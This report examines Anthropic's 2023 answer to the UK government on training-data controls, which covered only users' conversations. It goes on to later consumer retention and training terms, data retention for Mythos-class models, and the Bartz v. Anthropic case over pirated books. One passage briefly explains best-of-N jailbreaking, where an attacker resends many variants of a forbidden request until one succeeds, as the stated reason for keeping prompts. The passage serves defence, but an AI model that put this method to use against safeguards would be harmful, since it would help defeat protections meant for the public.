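# Anthropic's 2023 answer to the UK government on training-data controls and audits

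## What the UK government asked and what Anthropic answered

In October 2023 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude family of AI models, published its answers to questions from the UK government. The government had asked several leading AI companies how they keep their most capable systems safe. The questions covered nine areas. One of them, "data input controls and audit", concerned how a company collects and checks the data its models learn from, and how it removes what should not be there. Nearly all of Anthropic's roughly 500-word answer on that area instead covers how long the company keeps its users' conversations and when it may train on them.

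The difference comes from the way companies build language models. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web and from books. The developer then fine-tunes the model on smaller collections chosen to shape its behaviour. The text used in both stages is training data. What people later type into the finished product is not, unless the company uses those conversations for further training. A developer can control its training data by selecting sources, filtering out unwanted material before training, or auditing a dataset, which means systematically checking what it contains and where it came from.

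### The request and its timing

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, asked the questions in September 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit that the government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. They covered data, plans for handling more capable models, testing, information sharing, security, the reporting of vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated material, research on risks, and misuse. Anthropic replied by letter and later put its answers online, with one page for each area. The index to those pages, *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*, dates the letter 5 October 2023.

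The companies' replies became public on 27 October. The UK Government's press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inflection, a late addition, was the seventh company. At the same time, the government published its own catalogue of good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), with a chapter on each of the nine areas. The guidance is not binding, and the government described it as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies. Six of the areas cover commitments that many leading companies had already made in July 2023. Data controls are one of two areas that the government added, so companies had no July pledge on them to repeat.

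Anthropic's letter is thus three weeks older than the guidance. But in a ministerial statement of 9 November, reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2023), the government later welcomed the seven companies' policies as a response to the guidance. That cannot be true of Anthropic's letter, at least, and any comparison of the two documents has to account for their order.

### Four practices for training data

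The data chapter starts from the premise that training data affects how a system behaves and what risks it poses. Biased or inaccurate data can make a system work worse for some groups. If a dataset includes personal information, a determined user may be able to extract it from the model with clever prompts. Some material, such as instructions for making weapons, may make a model more dangerous if someone misuses it. The UK Government bases four practices on these concerns, presented in the order they would apply to a dataset.

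To collect data responsibly, a company should take account of the applicable law before it gathers anything. This may mean establishing a legal basis for processing the data and understanding "any copyright considerations that might apply". The company should also consider collecting less data. The government mentions data pruning, which cuts a dataset down to its more useful parts and can improve a model's performance while reducing the amount of text it needs.

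Once the data is in hand, the company should audit it before training on it. The audit should extend to the small datasets for fine-tuning as well as the huge ones for pre-training, and even to the datasets that customers bring to adapt a model to their own purposes. Since nobody can read trillions of words, the government suggests automated classifiers with human checks, and outside experts where the danger is hard for a layperson to spot, as with biological weapons. Auditors should look for five kinds of content:

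- information that could add to a model's dangerous capabilities;
- private or sensitive information;
- biases;
- harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material or hate speech;
- misinformation.

They should also assess the composition of the whole dataset, including its sources and provenance, and record their findings. Copyrighted material is not one of the five kinds of content, so a collection of pirated novels could pass every one of those checks. Only the questions about provenance and copyright would reveal the problem.

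Mitigation means acting on the results. The obvious step is to remove harmful data, but a company may also keep some of it, with labels, to teach a model what to refuse, or add data where a group of people is missing. The government acknowledges that removal has limits, because a model may infer a fact that its developers took out of the dataset.

The last practice is external scrutiny, under which companies should let independent parties audit their training data and tell users and other outsiders about the results of their own audits. Because training data is commercially sensitive, the government proposes that auditors could work with synthetic substitutes or through access arrangements that protect privacy. General facts, such as the data's sources, could go into public transparency reports, while more sensitive findings could go to regulators.

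### What the data section contains

Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* begins with how long the company keeps users' personal data. For consumer products and trial versions, Anthropic keeps it for as long as it reasonably needs to under its privacy policy; for business customers, the period depends on the contract. For example, where a product lets people return to saved conversations, Anthropic stores the prompts (what the user typed) and outputs (what Claude replied) to provide that feature.

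The next two items, on business customers and on consumers, are the longest and contain all the data section's material on training. Both set deadlines for deletion and limit what Anthropic may do with the conversations in the meantime. Anthropic promises not to train on a business customer's conversations unless the customer reports them to the company or joins an opt-in group, and then only after de-identifying them. It makes a similar promise to consumers, except that it may also use conversations that come up for safety review to improve its detection of abuse, including by training models for its trust and safety team.

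The remaining items briefly cover storing safety scores and users' feedback, and deleting information at a user's request. Retention periods across the whole list range from 30 days to ten years. In a final paragraph, Anthropic gives its criteria for deciding how long to keep personal data, including the nature of the data and the company's legal obligations. It also reserves the right to keep anonymised data for longer.

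That is the entire answer. Anthropic does not mention the text on which it pre-trained Claude. The words "dataset", "copyright" and "bias" do not occur, and "audit" occurs only in the heading. Set against the UK guidance, the result looks like this:

| Practice in the UK guidance | What the data section contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible collection, including legal basis and copyright | Conditions for training on users' conversations; nothing on any other source | Partly answered |
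| Audit of data before training | Nothing | Not addressed |
| Mitigation after an audit, such as removal | Nothing, apart from de-identifying business customers' conversations | Not addressed |
| External scrutiny of training data | Nothing | Not addressed |

The "partly" is generous but defensible, because a rule that keeps conversations out of training unless the customer agrees is a control on data input and covers one real source of training data. De-identification also looks a little like mitigation, but Anthropic presents it as a routine step for a narrow set of data, with no audit to check it.

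### How the answer compared with others

Within days, 15 researchers had scored the companies' replies against the UK guidance. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, published the results for each company in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. The researchers counted 42 practices in the guidance and gave a company 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for perhaps meeting it and 0 for failing to meet it. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%.

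Anthropic lost points mainly on data. The reviewers wrote that it "seems to have misunderstood the Government as referring only to user data" and so gave no details of responsible collection, audits or mitigation. Their assessment was stricter than the table above, giving the company no visible credit for its rules on conversations.

Anthropic ranked first with 82%, or about 69 of 84 points, despite leaving one of the nine areas almost empty. The four practices on data were worth only 8 points in total, so a company that wrote nothing about data could still have scored 90%. First place is therefore very weak evidence of how Anthropic handled its training data. The reviewers were also scoring what companies had written, in an exercise they themselves called rapid.

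The other five companies in the review all said something about training data under the same heading. Google DeepMind (2023) described its procedure most fully. A team that wants to use a dataset for research, including for pre-training, must submit a "data ingestion request" to a dedicated data team. Research, ethics, security, commercial and legal staff then help review the data's origins, content and licence. The reviewers may have the data altered before use, for example by filtering it to comply with the law. If they approve it, the data team catalogues it and controls who has access, and the teams involved document the review. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues singled out this policy as notable and novel. It closely matches the collection and audit practices in the guidance, and Anthropic could have described a similar process if it had one.

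OpenAI (2023) named three sources of training data: public information on the internet, licensed material, and information from users and the people it employs as trainers. It said it filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly aggregate personal information, and it explained how website owners can block its crawler. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) also briefly lists sources and states that the company reviews datasets for bias, toxicity and legal problems before training its Titan models on them. Meta (2023) reported pre-training its Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from publicly available sources, after excluding certain sites known to hold a lot of information about private individuals.

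Several of these replies also cover users' data. Meta described at some length what it does with chats. Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models, first described its internal rules for assessing datasets, then covered customers' prompts, encryption and the right to delete. Anthropic was the only company to write solely about users' conversations.

None of the other companies' answers would have let an outsider check much. Meta disclosed that it trained some models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but for text from other sources the companies named only broad categories, and "publicly available" can describe either a government report or an illegal copy of a bestseller. According to the review, no company met the practice on external scrutiny, so Anthropic's silence on that point did not put it behind its competitors.

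Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on the danger of human extinction from advanced AI, reviewed the nine areas in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. He called data controls "fine, though pretty minor" and doubted that they would matter for long. He ranked Anthropic's policies as the best of the set, but found none of the companies' policies close to adequate. Soares was asking what would stop AI systems more intelligent than people from causing a catastrophe, and filtering a dataset does little by that standard. His preferred answer was an indefinite halt to the development of such systems. He was commenting on the government's one-line summary of the area, which leaves out copyright and privacy, so his judgement does not extend to them. He also held that companies' written answers matter less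 than their "actual behavior on the ground", which is a reason to give the area more weight, since checking that behaviour for training data means finding out what the companies collected.

### Was it a misreading?

On a charitable reading, Anthropic answered the question it received. Its letter predates the published guidance, and "data input" is ambiguous because a prompt is also data that somebody puts into a model. The wording Anthropic received in September is not known. Even the number of areas is uncertain, since Google DeepMind wrote that the government had asked about seven, but its response used the same nine headings as everyone else's.

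Amazon's reply is the best clue to what the government asked. Most of its answers follow a passage addressed to the company ("Please describe..."), which looks like the government's own text. The passage on data mentions concerns about privacy, copyright and bias. It includes a request for the policies by which the company will "collect, curate, and manage access to data used throughout the AI lifecycle", and it specifies pre-training, fine-tuning and post-deployment. If Anthropic received the same words, which is likely but unproven, the charitable explanation is half right. Users' conversations were a proper part of the answer, given the references to "privacy" and "post-deployment", but a careful reader would have seen that more was wanted, because "pre-training" and "copyright" cannot refer to those conversations alone.

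Timing is a weaker excuse than it first appears. The government states in the guidance that it shared the document with the companies before publication. It gives no date, so Anthropic may not have seen a draft by 5 October. Still, the company published its answers on 27 October and could have added a paragraph in between. It seems to have known the government's newer wording by the time it built its web pages. Its index has the heading "Preventing and monitoring model misuse", exactly as in the guidance, whereas Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta used "Post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse" or something very close to it. The index also has "Prioritising research on risks posed by AI", with the guidance's British spelling. The government's web page collecting the replies, also headed *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), describes the data area in one line as a way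 to "identify and remove training data" that could make models more dangerous. Anyone at Anthropic who compared that line with the company's data section would have noticed the mismatch.

The page would look the same if Anthropic had written it that way on purpose. AI companies commonly treat their training data as a trade secret, as Amazon said in its reply, and a US court later found that Anthropic by then held millions of books from pirate libraries. This gave Anthropic a reason to say little about its sources, but it isn't evidence that the company did so intentionally, and the reviewers who read the answer at the time thought it was a mistake.

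## What Anthropic promised about users' data, and what changed

Anthropic's answer gave rules for users' conversations that are specific enough to compare with the company's later terms. Since 2023 Anthropic has kept its main promise to business customers, but it has reversed the default for consumers and may now train on their conversations unless they opt out.

### The rules in the data section

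Anthropic deleted business customers' prompts and outputs from its back-end systems within 30 days, unless it and the customer agreed otherwise. These customers include firms that use Claude through the API, which lets other software send prompts to the model. The limit was 90 days for consumers, who use products such as the Claude.ai website. Neither limit covered saved conversations, which stayed in the product.

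Anthropic kept conversations for longer if they appeared to break its Acceptable Use Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. It kept these for 90 days for business customers and up to two years for consumers. It kept safety classification scores, which are automated ratings of whether a conversation breaks the rules, for seven years, and feedback for ten. According to Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), when a user rated a reply with a thumbs up or down, the company stored the related conversation too. A consumer's chat could therefore be kept for ten years, about 40 times the normal limit, because of a single rating.

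The exception that let Anthropic train on consumers' flagged conversations without permission covered models that write text, as Claude does, as well as classifiers. Anthropic's 2024 policy stated that it used flagged material, once separated from the user's ID, to train both classifiers and "internal generative models". Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* reported in December 2024 that flagged material improved the abuse detection systems "though not the models themselves", which can be right only if "the models" means those Anthropic released.

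### Each rule in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic now sets out its data rules for consumers and business customers on separate help pages. The main pages for consumers are *How long do you store my data?* and *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). Business customers have *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *How do you use personal data in model training?*

| Rule | Data section, 2023 | December 2026 |
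|---|---|---|
| Keeping business and API conversations | 30 days, unless agreed otherwise | 30 days for the API, unless agreed otherwise; special rules for the most capable models |
| Keeping consumer conversations | 90 days | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; 30 days if not |
| Keeping flagged business conversations | 90 days | Up to 2 years |
| Keeping flagged consumer conversations | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |
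| Keeping safety scores | 7 years | Up to 7 years, for flagged conversations |
| Keeping feedback | 10 years | 5 years |
| Training on business conversations | Only with permission | Only with permission |
| Training on consumer conversations | Only with permission, except flagged ones | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off; flagged ones in either case |

Several of these changes favour users. Anthropic has halved the retention period for feedback, and the limit for consumers who refuse training is now shorter than in 2023. The second reduction came before the new consumer terms. In 2024, Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* still gave 90 days, but by August 2025 the company was calling 30 days its "existing" period.

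In October 2025, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data* gave a 30-day limit on back-end storage for people who refused to let their data be used for training. The current version omits that limit and gives a 30-day limit only for chats that the user deletes.

Anthropic may now keep business customers' flagged conversations about eight times as long as before. Its current page on training also omits the 2023 promise to de-identify business customers' material before training on it.

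### The consumer terms of August 2025

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would ask consumers to let it train its models on their chats and coding sessions. The new terms covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the programming tool Claude Code when people used it through those accounts. They did not cover the API or the versions of Claude for businesses, government and education.

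New users would make the choice when they signed up, and existing users would see it in a pop-up window. They had until 28 September to decide, but Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that the deadline later moved to 8 October. After that, nobody could continue using Claude without choosing. Anthropic would keep the data for five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days, as before, if not. The terms applied only to new chats and old ones that the user resumed, and people could change the setting at any time.

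The pop-up's design favored accepting. A screenshot in The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* shows a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" and a small training switch that was already on. Anyone who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch agreed to both the new terms and training.

Anthropic presented this as giving users "the choice to allow their data to be used". The Privacy Policy's wording of the same rule, quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, allows Anthropic to train on conversations "unless you opt out through your account settings". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, which is more informative because it specifies what happens when a user leaves the setting alone.

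The new clause also expanded the exception for flagged conversations. The text ConductAtlas recorded lets Anthropic use them to "advance AI safety research" as well as to detect harmful content and enforce its policies, even if the user has opted out. The help page on training still has the narrower 2023 wording.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for wanting the data. Users' conversations would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats, and they would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. The longer retention period would support both kinds of work. The safety reason is somewhat persuasive, even though Anthropic could already train on flagged chats, because those don't include the harmful conversations that a detector missed. But the only justification either reason provides for having the switch on from the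 start is that more people would then leave it on.

That default drew most of the criticism. The Decoder called the pop-up a dark pattern, an interface that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. It argued that the design clearly failed the standard for consent under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which does not accept boxes ticked in advance. This objection is strong if Anthropic relies on consent, but European law also lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests", unless people's rights override them. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic gave legitimate interests as its basis for training on de-identified conversations. If it still relies on that basis, a regulator would have to weigh the company's interests against its users', and the pre-set switch would not settle the matter.

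King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University studied the privacy policies of six US developers, including Anthropic, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). They concluded that all six appeared to train on chats by default. For Anthropic, that is true only of the new terms. The researchers worried that people do not meaningfully consent, since few read privacy policies, and that chats can contain health details or other sensitive information. Anthropic said it uses automated processes to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data", but gave no figure for how much they miss.

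Anthropic published an announcement of the change and showed every existing user a notice, so it was unfair of *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, a Stanford CIS article about the study, to call it a "quiet change". The article's advice to opt out where possible is better founded. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had a similar default for ChatGPT from the beginning. Anthropic was therefore giving up a difference from its main competitor.

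### One conversation under both sets of rules

Suppose in October 2023 a woman uses Claude.ai to write to her landlord about damp in her flat, and mentions her son's asthma. The conversation stays in her account, but Anthropic deletes its back-end copy within 90 days and does not train on the text. If a safety classifier mistakenly flags the chat, the company may keep it for up to two years and use it to train safety models. If she sends feedback on the reply, the retention period is ten years, and Anthropic may use the material for training.

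If she has the same conversation on 1 December 2026 with the training switch on, Anthropic may hold a de-identified copy in its training pipelines until December 2031. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have deleted the back-end copy by 1 March 2027. With the switch off, the company does not train on the chat, and under the limit it announced in 2025, it would delete the back-end copy by the end of December 2026. Anthropic also excludes incognito chats from training, whatever the setting. A mistaken flag has much the same effect as in 2023, but Anthropic now keeps feedback for five years.

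If she changes her mind, she can delete the chat or turn the switch off. Anthropic will then leave the conversation out of future training, but will not remove it from a training run already in progress or from a finished model.

The new rules can also cover old conversations. If she reopens her 2023 chat with the switch on, it becomes a resumed chat, and Anthropic may use "the entire related conversation" for training. That appears to include the messages she wrote when the company was promising not to train on them.

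### Business customers and the Mythos-class models

The ban on training without permission still stands for business customers. Anthropic does not train on their chats or coding sessions unless they join its Development Partner Program, report material to the company or otherwise explicitly opt in. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), Anthropic said it had "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". This is the company's own account, but its published terms from 2023 onwards are consistent with it.

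The 2023 rule let these business customers agree a different retention period with Anthropic. Some had arranged zero data retention, meaning Anthropic does not store their prompts and outputs after processing them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew the zero-retention option for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is restricted to approved partners.

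The policy first appeared as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The current version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, uses the company's wider term for models whose capabilities call for additional safeguards. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, then deletes them automatically unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. This made no difference to most customers, because consumer plans and ordinary API use already involved retention. But organisations that previously had zero retention now have their data kept for at least 30 days when they use these models.

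Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will succeed. Each may look harmless, and a system that discards every prompt after checking it cannot detect the pattern. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter.

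Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule led Microsoft to restrict its internal use of the models and prevented firms in finance, health care and law from adopting them. On 1 September, less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the conversations in cloud storage they control, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search for misuse across requests and send any warnings to the customer's staff. Eligible customers could have zero retention on the Fable models until the new system was ready.

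The system reached public beta in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor the cloud providers' staff can review the conversations, and that the conversations are not used to train models or classifiers. Bonifacic (2026) also reported, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that Anthropic had relaxed the June rule. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which now lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable, still sets a 30-day minimum retention period by default and describes zero retention as a temporary option that the company may withdraw.

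### A commitment or a description?

The 2023 text can be read as a description of Anthropic's practice at the time or as a promise about the future. Anthropic began by tying the retention of consumers' data to its Privacy Policy, and it wrote most of the rules in the present tense, as a company would when describing its current practice. But on training with consumers' chats, it wrote "We will not use", which sounds like a promise in a letter to a government.

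The phrase was standard wording, though. Anthropic used almost the same sentence, with the same exceptions, in its May 2024 Privacy Policy, where it also reserved the right to update the policy "from time to time". It kept the sentence in the version that took effect on 19 February 2025. The list of retention periods was standard too. The 2024 help page lists nearly the same items in the same order, but says "you" where the data section says "users". Anthropic probably took the text for the government from its existing privacy terms.

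The old sentence allowed training when users had "explicitly" opted in, while the 2025 terms allow it "unless you opt out", which requires no explicit permission. It could be argued that pressing "Accept" still satisfies the old sentence, but it is a poor example of explicit permission when the switch next to it is already on.

Anthropic largely kept to the earlier rule for conversations people had under it, since the new terms applied to old chats only if users resumed them. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that its commitments had not changed, including that users can control whether their conversations are used to improve its models. Users also had that control in 2023, but they did not have to do anything then to keep their chats out of training.

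The data section is best read as a description of the privacy policy at the time. Anthropic did not say how long the rules would hold or commit to telling the government if they changed. The deadline for accepting the new consumer terms fell two years and three days after the date of the letter.

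## Where the books in Anthropic's library came from

Three days after the UK publication, Anthropic did describe its training data to the US Copyright Office, which was asking, as part of an inquiry into AI, what materials companies use to train language models. Anthropic's comments, dated 30 October, listed no collection of books among its sources (Anthropic, 2023). Court records later showed that Anthropic had by then downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries, which are online collections of books copied without the rights holders' permission.

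### What Anthropic told the Copyright Office

Anthropic listed four sources for Claude's training data: publicly available information on the internet as of December 2022, non-public datasets it obtained commercially, material from users and hired contractors, and data it generated itself. It gave more detail on web crawling. It said its crawler followed industry practice on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants automated visitors to leave alone, and did not enter password-protected pages or bypass CAPTCHAs. Anthropic also wrote that it conducted "legal and ethical diligence on the data that we use" and removed duplicates.

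This gives little detail, but it is about as much as OpenAI told the UK government, and it would have filled part of the gap in Anthropic's reply. Anthropic was probably already working on the filing when it wrote to the government, because the filing's footnotes cite several web pages as accessed on 28 September 2023, a week before the date of its letter.

Apart from citing court cases, Anthropic mentioned books only in a footnote about out-of-print titles. Its list could still be accurate. "Publicly available" could cover a pirate library, since anyone can download from one. If no released version of Claude was trained on the pirated copies, as Anthropic later certified, they did not belong on a list of Claude's sources. But nobody at the Copyright Office would have learned from the filing that the company held pirated books.

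Anthropic also argued against having to disclose much more. It said a European Union proposal that developers summarise their use of copyrighted works would be difficult, "if not impossible", to put into practice. Its reasons included the effort of building a registry of all the works and the need to protect confidential information.

Anthropic argued that training is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It said the copying was "merely an intermediate step" towards a model that produces new text. It relied on cases such as *Authors Guild v. Google*, which allowed Google to scan whole books for a search tool, and *Sega v. Accolade*, which allowed a company to copy game software to make compatible games.

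### Seven million downloads, then millions of purchases

Most of what is known about the books comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson brought in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* of 23 June 2025. Anthropic had asked him to decide the fair use question before trial, and at that stage a judge must accept the opposing side's version of any disputed facts. His account is therefore not a jury's verdict, though he drew heavily on Anthropic's internal messages and its answers to the writers' lawyers.

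In January or February 2021, within weeks of Anthropic's founding, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 Anthropic added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Each time, according to Alsup, Mann or the company knew that the copies were pirated. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". The totals include duplicates. Graeber's *The Good Nurse*, for example, was in the library five times.

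As it trained more models, Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model. It also became "not so gung ho about" training on the pirated copies "for legal reasons". Alsup gave no date for this change, but he placed it before February 2024. Anthropic kept the files anyway. It planned to "store everything forever" and saw no compelling reason to delete a book, even one it never used to train a model.

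When Anthropic answered the UK government and the Copyright Office in October 2023, it had held Books3 for more than two and a half years and PiLiMi for 15 months. It had not yet begun buying print books to scan, so every book collection that Alsup identified as being in the library at that date came from a pirate source.

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. That spring he sent an email or two to major publishers about licences for AI training, then let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books, many second-hand, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed and scanned the pages, and threw away the paper. The scans included all nine books over which the three authors were suing. Anthropic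 had also pirated at least two books by each of them.

### How a book became training data

Anthropic kept the pirated and scanned files together in what it called a "research library". From there, a book went through several stages before a model learned from it:

1. Engineers browsed the library and its catalogues, checking a book's language and subject and whether its author was famous. They then chose a set of books for a data mix, the selection of datasets used to train a particular model, and made working copies of them.
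2. Anthropic cleaned each working copy, removing headers, footers, page numbers and other text of little value.
3. It converted the cleaned text into tokens, each represented by a number, and reduced some words to simpler forms, such as "studying" to "study".
4. During training it copied the tokens repeatedly, while the model picked up statistical relationships between them and trillions of other fragments of text.

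The authors argued that the finished model also contained compressed copies of their books, and Alsup assumed for the purposes of his ruling that it did.

Engineers varied the number and selection of books in the training mix and measured the effect on the model. They particularly valued "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". Even a mix of mostly other text needed hundreds of thousands of books.

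Anthropic could therefore control its data. When cleaning the data, it could delete duplicates and remove a book or a whole category if it found a reason to. It is not known how often Anthropic used this ability, or whether it ever removed a book because the copy was pirated.

Anthropic could also have summarised LibGen, PiLiMi and Books3, or even listed their contents, with little effort. It had downloaded catalogues with LibGen and PiLiMi that gave details such as title, author and ISBN, and most of the filenames in Books3 identified the book inside. Its objection to the European proposal is stronger for web pages, which often carry no information about who owns the rights.

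Anthropic could also tell which collections had gone into which models. During the lawsuit it gave the authors a spreadsheet showing the composition of various data mixes, then withdrew it in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing about the document when Alsup ruled. He noted that Anthropic had more information than it had given the court, and he held the gaps against it. Anthropic may have compiled the spreadsheet for the lawsuit, but it needed records of what it had used to do so. It said that estimating how many times it had copied each book would be impractical, but it did not need that number to answer the UK government.

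The government also asked how companies manage access to their data, at least in the wording of the request that Amazon reproduced. Alsup concluded that the library copies "lacked internal controls limiting access and use". Hundreds of engineers could access them and make more copies. He did not say whether this was already true in 2023.

### Three rulings on three kinds of copying

Alsup ruled that copying the authors' books to train particular models was fair use. He considered it highly "transformative", meaning that a model that writes new text serves a very different purpose from the books it learned from. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their work, and he wrote that such a claim would make this "a different case". They did argue that AI would flood the market with competing books, but Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well could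 have the same effect, and that copyright law does not protect authors from competition.

He found that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for a narrower reason. Each scan replaced a print copy that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed. Scanning saved space and made the text searchable, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had shared the files outside the company.

Alsup ruled that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic argued that the library was just a stage in training, much as it had told the Copyright Office that copying was an intermediate step. Alsup disagreed, because the company kept every copy for whatever use might come up, including copies it had decided never to train on. The cases Anthropic had cited in 2023 did not help it, because Google had worked from books that libraries already held and Accolade had bought the games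 it copied. Alsup doubted that a company could justify downloading a pirated book even if it used the file only for training and then deleted it immediately, but he did not have to decide that.

As a result, Anthropic could lawfully train on a novel and still be liable for how it got the file. Under the UK guidance, companies should consider copyright before collecting data, and Anthropic's legal trouble arose from how it collected books. Other courts may rule differently, since a trial judge's ruling does not bind them and the case ended before an appeal court could review the decision.

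### The settlement

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, but the parties announced a settlement on 26 August 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,000 for each book covered. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement by one of the authors' law firms, the company must also destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies made from them. The agreement settles only past claims. It gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and rights holders can still sue over Claude's output.

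The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, the news agency AP (2026) reported. That is far fewer than seven million, partly because the library contained duplicates and partly because books had to meet conditions for inclusion. A book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, as Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* explains. The copyright owner also had to have registered it within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded it. Books that Anthropic took only from Books3 do not qualify. Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* appears to be one of them, since Alsup listed a pirated copy in Books3 but in neither of the other collections.

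Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. She rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The *Status Report* (2026) from the authors' and publishers' lawyers in Bartz v. Anthropic states that the only timely appeals concern legal fees. By early September, Anthropic had paid in $1.05 billion, and rights holders had filed claims for 449,731 books.

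The lawyers expected a first payment of about $2,204 per book. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled it for the week of 23 November. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that the money had started to arrive. Anthropic's last $450 million was due by September 2027, or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported that the company's stock market listing in November had triggered the earlier deadline.

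Anthropic has not admitted breaking the law, and no jury decided whether it did. In the parties' *Case Management Statement* in Bartz v. Anthropic, filed in January 2026, nearly five months after the settlement, the company still "disputes infringement" and maintains that any use it made of the books was for training and lawful.

### Which models learned from the pirated books

AP reported that Anthropic had used pirated copies to train Claude, but in the settlement the company certified that it had not used LibGen or PiLiMi material, in Lieff Cabraser's words, "in any commercial models". The Bartz v. Anthropic class counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) describes the same certification as covering "any released model".

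Anthropic did train some models on pirated books. Alsup found that it had used parts of all three collections, including at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi. Both statements can be true if those models were experimental and were never released. Alsup also referred to the use of the authors' books to train "Claude and its precursors". But Anthropic had scanned copies of the same books by 2025, so this does not show that a released Claude was trained on the pirated copies.

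The certification is probably accurate in what it covers, since a false statement in a court-approved settlement would be a serious risk for Anthropic. But it is only Anthropic's own statement about its models, and Lieff Cabraser's summary does not mention Books3. The withdrawn spreadsheet, or the records behind it, could show whether any released model was trained on that collection.

### What later lawsuits allege

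Some newer lawsuits make further claims about where Anthropic's data came from, but no court has upheld them. A group of music publishers alleged in a January *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had also used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to take their compositions from pirate libraries. If so, the pirated library contained music as well as the kind of books at issue in *Bartz*. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint* (2026), from August, alleges that Mann downloaded LibGen at Amodei's direction. Alsup had quoted Amodei on avoiding the "slog" but had not written that Amodei ordered the download.

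Reddit has accused Anthropic of training on its content without permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. Bloomberg Government also noted that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had not publicly disclosed any licensing deals with major publishers by the September 2025 settlement.

### Anthropic's current account of its sources

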